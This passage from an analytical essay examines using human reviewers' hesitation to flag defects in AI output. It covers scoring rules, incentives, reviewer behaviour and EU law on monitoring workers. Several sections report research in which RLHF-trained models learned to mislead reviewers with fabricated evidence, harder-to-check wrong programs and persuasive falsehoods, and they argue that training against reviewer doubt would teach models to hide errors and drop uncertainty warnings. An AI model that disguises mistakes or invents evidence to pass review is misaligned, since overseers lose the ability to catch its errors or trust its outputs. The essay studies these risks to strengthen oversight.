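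CONCERN, the system based on nurses' charting, is the strongest support for inferring doubts instead of asking about them, but few AI review teams have records of known outcomes to learn from, as a hospital does. Both methods may also fail when reviewers are confidently wrong, as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study often were.

Asking takes more of the reviewers' time than logging does. A ten-second question on each of 10,000 items would take about 28 hours. A button that reviewers press only when something bothers them would take under an hour and a half for 1,030 presses of five seconds each, but an unpressed button could mean either that the reviewer had no doubt or that they weren't paying attention. Logging takes no extra time from reviewers, but it requires building the software and checking the signals separately for each type of work, because a pause that is informative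 for contracts may not be for code. Both approaches need to be tested with seeded defects to show whether they work.

Reviewers have more control over what they reveal when they answer questions than when their activity is logged. They can decide what to disclose and explain it. Logs may expose a doubt that a reviewer chose to keep private, or reveal an illness, a disability or difficulty with the language. The organisation should therefore tell reviewers what it records and why, and let them correct wrong inferences, for instance by marking a pause as a phone call. When a reviewer deletes a comment, it could record the deletion but not the text.

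It is sensible for most organisations to add a doubt button first and use logs only if they improve on it. To test this, an organisation can take the approved items where nobody pressed the button and compare how often reviews were slow for seeded defects and for sound items of similar length and difficulty. If slow reviews are no more common for the defects, there is no reason to use review times to choose items for second review.

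## What happens when hesitation is rewarded, penalised or monitored

Even if reviewers do take longer over work that contains defects, the pattern may fade once an organisation acts on it. Reviewers may behave differently when a pause has consequences, and a model trained on their reactions may learn to avoid causing pauses. The organisation would also be collecting data on what its workers feel or think, which European law restricts.

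### Reviewers who learn what a pause costs

If reviewers are asked to explain every slow approval, the easiest way to avoid the extra work is to click sooner or choose "very sure" every time. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to type in a correction was enough to discourage flags, and having to meet with a second reviewer would probably discourage them more.

An organisation could also make the opposite mistake and reward slow reviews as a sign of care, which would give reviewers a reason to leave items open while doing something else. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 approved items with 100 defects, where hesitation flags 40% of the defective items and 10% of the sound ones.

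| How reviewers respond | Defects marked | Items marked | Items read for each defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 1,030 | 26 |
| They hide half of their hesitations | 20 | 515 | 26 |
| They also pause on 30% of the other items | 58 | 3,721 | 64 |

When reviewers hide their hesitations, second reviewers find defects at the same rate and have less to read, so the system seems to work well. Only a check of the unmarked items would reveal the 20 defects that it no longer marks. The loss could be larger, because people who hurry to avoid a pause may also miss more defects.

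Pay can distort confidence ratings too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge whether AI-written programs were correct. A right verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong one earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" always earned $2. For someone whose chance of being right is *p*, the average pay is therefore

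- 1 + 8*p* dollars for claiming 100% confidence,
- 2 + 2*p* dollars for claiming 75%,
- 2 dollars for "unsure".

Claiming certainty is the best strategy whenever *p* is above one in six, so even a reviewer with a 50% chance of being right should claim it. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people earn most, on average, by stating their real confidence. One example uses the Brier score:

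pay = $10 × (1 − (*c* − *o*)²),

where *c* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The table compares average pay under the two schemes.

| Stated confidence | Wen and colleagues, real chance 50% | Wen and colleagues, real chance 75% | Brier rule, real chance 50% | Brier rule, real chance 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $2.00 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 75% | $3.00 | $3.50 | $6.88 | $8.13 |
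| 100% | $5.00 | $7.00 | $5.00 | $7.50 |

The Brier rule barely rewards careful review when defects are rare. If 1% of items are defective, a reviewer who approves everything unread and claims 99% confidence earns $9.90 per item, and perfect work earns only ten cents more. An organisation would do better to base the bonus on hidden test items, half of them with seeded defects, because the same reviewer would then average only $5.10 per item.

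Payment rules can also make it worthwhile to abstain. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes rules under which workers do best to answer a question only when their confidence is above a chosen threshold. *Double or Nothing* (2014) proves that, under certain conditions, only one such rule exists, and it works by multiplying the worker's bonus. With a threshold of 75%, a reviewer's $3 bonus would rise to $4 after a right answer to a test question, fall to zero after a wrong one, and stay the same after a skip. Someone who is 60% sure expects $2.40 from answering and should skip, while someone who is 90% sure expects $3.60 and should answer. In early trials on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the rule reduced errors without raising costs. But losing a whole bonus over one mistake is harsh, and cautious people might skip questions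 they would probably get right.

All of these schemes need items with known answers. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (de Alfaro, 2016) points out that if a supervisor checks randomly chosen workers, the number to check grows in proportion to the workforce. It proposes a hierarchy in which workers check one another and the supervisor checks only a few. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) instead pays people by comparing their reports with other people's, which requires no known answers. This is risky for collecting doubts, because if only one reviewer notices a defect, no other report will match theirs.

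Most of these results are mathematical and assume that people try to maximise their pay, which real reviewers may not do. After Wen and colleagues trained the model that wrote the programs, reviewers accepted more of its wrong programs, mainly with 75% confidence, even though claiming 100% would have paid more on average. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reviewers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program bug-free.

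The simplest protection is to make sure that doubt doesn't leave the reviewer worse off. A different person can do the second review, the reviewer's pay can cover the time a careful look takes, and managers can keep hesitation data out of appraisals.

### Models that learn not to cause doubt

Developers could go further and train a model to avoid causing hesitation, by lowering an output's reward whenever reviewers pause over it or say they are unsure. Training would then favour anything that makes reviewers hesitate less, including fewer mistakes, mistakes that are harder to notice, and a more confident tone. A defective output that nobody suspects would earn the same reward as a sound one. Where a mistake is hard to avoid and easy to disguise, training will tend to produce disguised mistakes, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

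The response-time methods described earlier already apply a mild form of this pressure, because they give higher scores to answers that win quickly.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that training on approval alone can make errors harder to catch. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For questions, the reward came from a model of human judgements. For programs, it depended on passing the two simplest tests available, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

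| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks themselves. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read and passed every test reviewers wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

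Response times would have given almost no warning. Reviewers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the original model's, and they used the full three minutes on the questions with both models. They were also more likely to accept the trained model's wrong answers to the questions with 100% confidence.

When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used small models by today's standards, and its reward didn't include hesitation. It shows that training against human judgement can hide errors, and training against human doubt probably can too.

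Later work supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a bias in preference data passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

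In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned reward only for changing a receiver's belief. One model's average effect on a stubborn receiver's belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86 during training. The models also learned to fabricate, and after 100 training steps their rate of using false information was 0.73 with a neutral receiver and nearly 1.0 with a stubborn one. A reviewer who hesitates is also hard to convince, so a model trained to overcome hesitation might learn similar tactics. The comparison is loose, since these models were rewarded for persuasion and a reviewer's job is to check.

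Penalising a model when reviewers hesitate could also discourage it from admitting uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters already mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to make assertions instead. If an AI-written medical summary warns that two sources disagree about a dose, a good reviewer should stop and check, and penalising the model for that pause would teach it to leave the warning out.

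### Re-checking items without training on doubt

Using doubt to choose items for second review is safer, because the second reviewer can reject a false answer that was stated confidently or pass a sound one that took a while to read. This matters most if the results later go into training.

In an invented example, a model's approved outputs contain 1,000 defects. Half are noticeable, and reviewers hesitate over 70% of them. The other half are hidden, and reviewers hesitate over 10% of them, the same rate as for sound outputs. Suppose training leaves 400 fewer noticeable defects. If the reward comes from second reviewers who examined the defects, the model might have fixed all 400. If the model is rewarded for less hesitation, it might have fixed 200 and turned the other 200 into hidden defects.

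| | Noticeable defects | Hidden defects | Defects nobody hesitates over | Likelihood ratio of hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 500 | 600 | 4 |
| All 400 fixed | 100 | 500 | 480 | 2 |
| 200 fixed, 200 hidden | 100 | 700 | 660 | 1.8 |

Training on hesitation still reduces the total from 1,000 defects to 800, which would look like progress, but more defects now pass without anyone hesitating. In this example, that happens whenever more than a third of the 400 become hidden rather than disappear.

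Hesitation becomes a weaker signal in both cases. The number of defects that reviewers hesitate over falls from 400 to 120 after the good outcome and to 140 after the bad one, so a company that tracked only hesitation could easily mistake one outcome for the other. It would need thorough checks of randomly chosen items to tell them apart.

Repeated re-checking can lead to the same problem more slowly. Each time the company retrains the model on its final verdicts, it corrects some of the defects that made reviewers hesitate and rewards the ones that everyone missed. Ordinary RLHF already has this flaw, and second review reduces it by correcting some verdicts. But second reviewers can also be fooled. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers who could write and run their own tests still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

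A company can also train against testers' doubt without meaning to. If it builds five versions of a model and releases the one testers hesitate over least, it is selecting for low hesitation, as a reward would. It should therefore keep some expert-checked items out of both training and version selection, and use them only to measure how many defects remain.

### Legal limits on watching reviewers

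The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published that month, is the main interpretation of the ban. It isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means.

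The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. This includes data from keystrokes, voice and eye tracking. The ban covers an AI system that infers emotions from how someone types, but not one that infers them from what the person writes. It protects contractors and volunteers as well as employees, so it also protects freelance labellers.

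It is unclear whether doubt counts as an emotion under the Act. The Act's examples include surprise, embarrassment and satisfaction but not doubt, and a reviewer who is 60% sure that a contract is sound is making a judgement about the contract. But the European Commission wants "emotions" read broadly. It treats systems that infer students' interest and attention, or employees' boredom, as prohibited, and these states seem no more emotional than doubt. Software is allowed to track where students look during an online exam, but not if it also infers anxiety. A company would have a better case that its system is legal if it used gaze to highlight a paragraph for re-checking than if it used gaze to label the reviewer "hesitant". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds similar uncertainty about moods and intentions.

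Response times alone are probably not biometric data. The Commission describes behavioural biometrics as capturing the distinctive way a person moves, including the rhythm of their movements, and the time between opening and approving an item reveals little about that. A detailed log of clicks and keystrokes is more likely to qualify. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that newer draft guidelines count click patterns as biometric data. The ban also applies only to AI systems, so it may not cover a fixed rule such as "re-check anything that took over ten minutes".

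Companies can't rely much on the safety exception. The Commission restricts it to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing fraud or theft. The Commission also expects employers to consider whether something less intrusive would work, and a doubt button often would.

Amendments in July 2026 left the emotion ban in place. They added two bans, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

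Response times linked to a named reviewer are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, even if they aren't biometric. In a 2022 case that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, but stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR that would weaken workers' rights over their data, according to a trade union institute's study covered in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

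People who label data through online platforms may have stronger protection. The Platform Work Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process data on a worker's "emotional or psychological state" or to infer that state. It covers online and self-employed workers, and the ban applies whether or not the data is biometric. Doubt is also easier to classify as a "psychological state" than as an emotion. A labelling platform that estimated workers' doubt from response times could therefore break this rule while complying with the AI Act.

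The directive also requires platforms to tell workers what they monitor and why, and to consult them when assessing the risks to their data. But it depends on national laws, and only four countries met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026). Ordinary employees have less specific protection. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that no current EU law covers every algorithmic tool used to manage them, and that a system can satisfy privacy rules and still impose unreasonable targets.

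### People who are slow for other reasons

Some people read slowly because they have dyslexia, use a screen reader or are working in a second language. Suppose a company flags any approval that is slower than 90% of the team's approvals of sound items. It would flag about 37% of the sound items approved by a reviewer who takes 60% longer than colleagues on everything, if review times vary as much as in the earlier example. The reviewer would seem to have many more doubts than colleagues, even though their work was just as good.

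Comparing reviewers with their own usual pace solves this problem only if they are slow on every kind of item. Someone working in a second language may be quick with code and slow with idioms, and a table may take far longer to read with a screen reader than a paragraph of the same length. To allow for this, the company would need many past items of each kind from each reviewer. Gaze and voice raise similar problems, and the AI Act warns that emotional expression varies between cultures and even within one person.

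An unnecessary second review does the reviewer little harm unless a manager sees the totals and concludes that the reviewer is indecisive. Reviewers should be able to turn timing off and use a doubt button instead, without having to give a reason.

Reviewers know which items slow them down for reasons unrelated to doubt, so consulting them before introducing such a system would help to find these problems early. Consultation need not make the technology less useful. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains.
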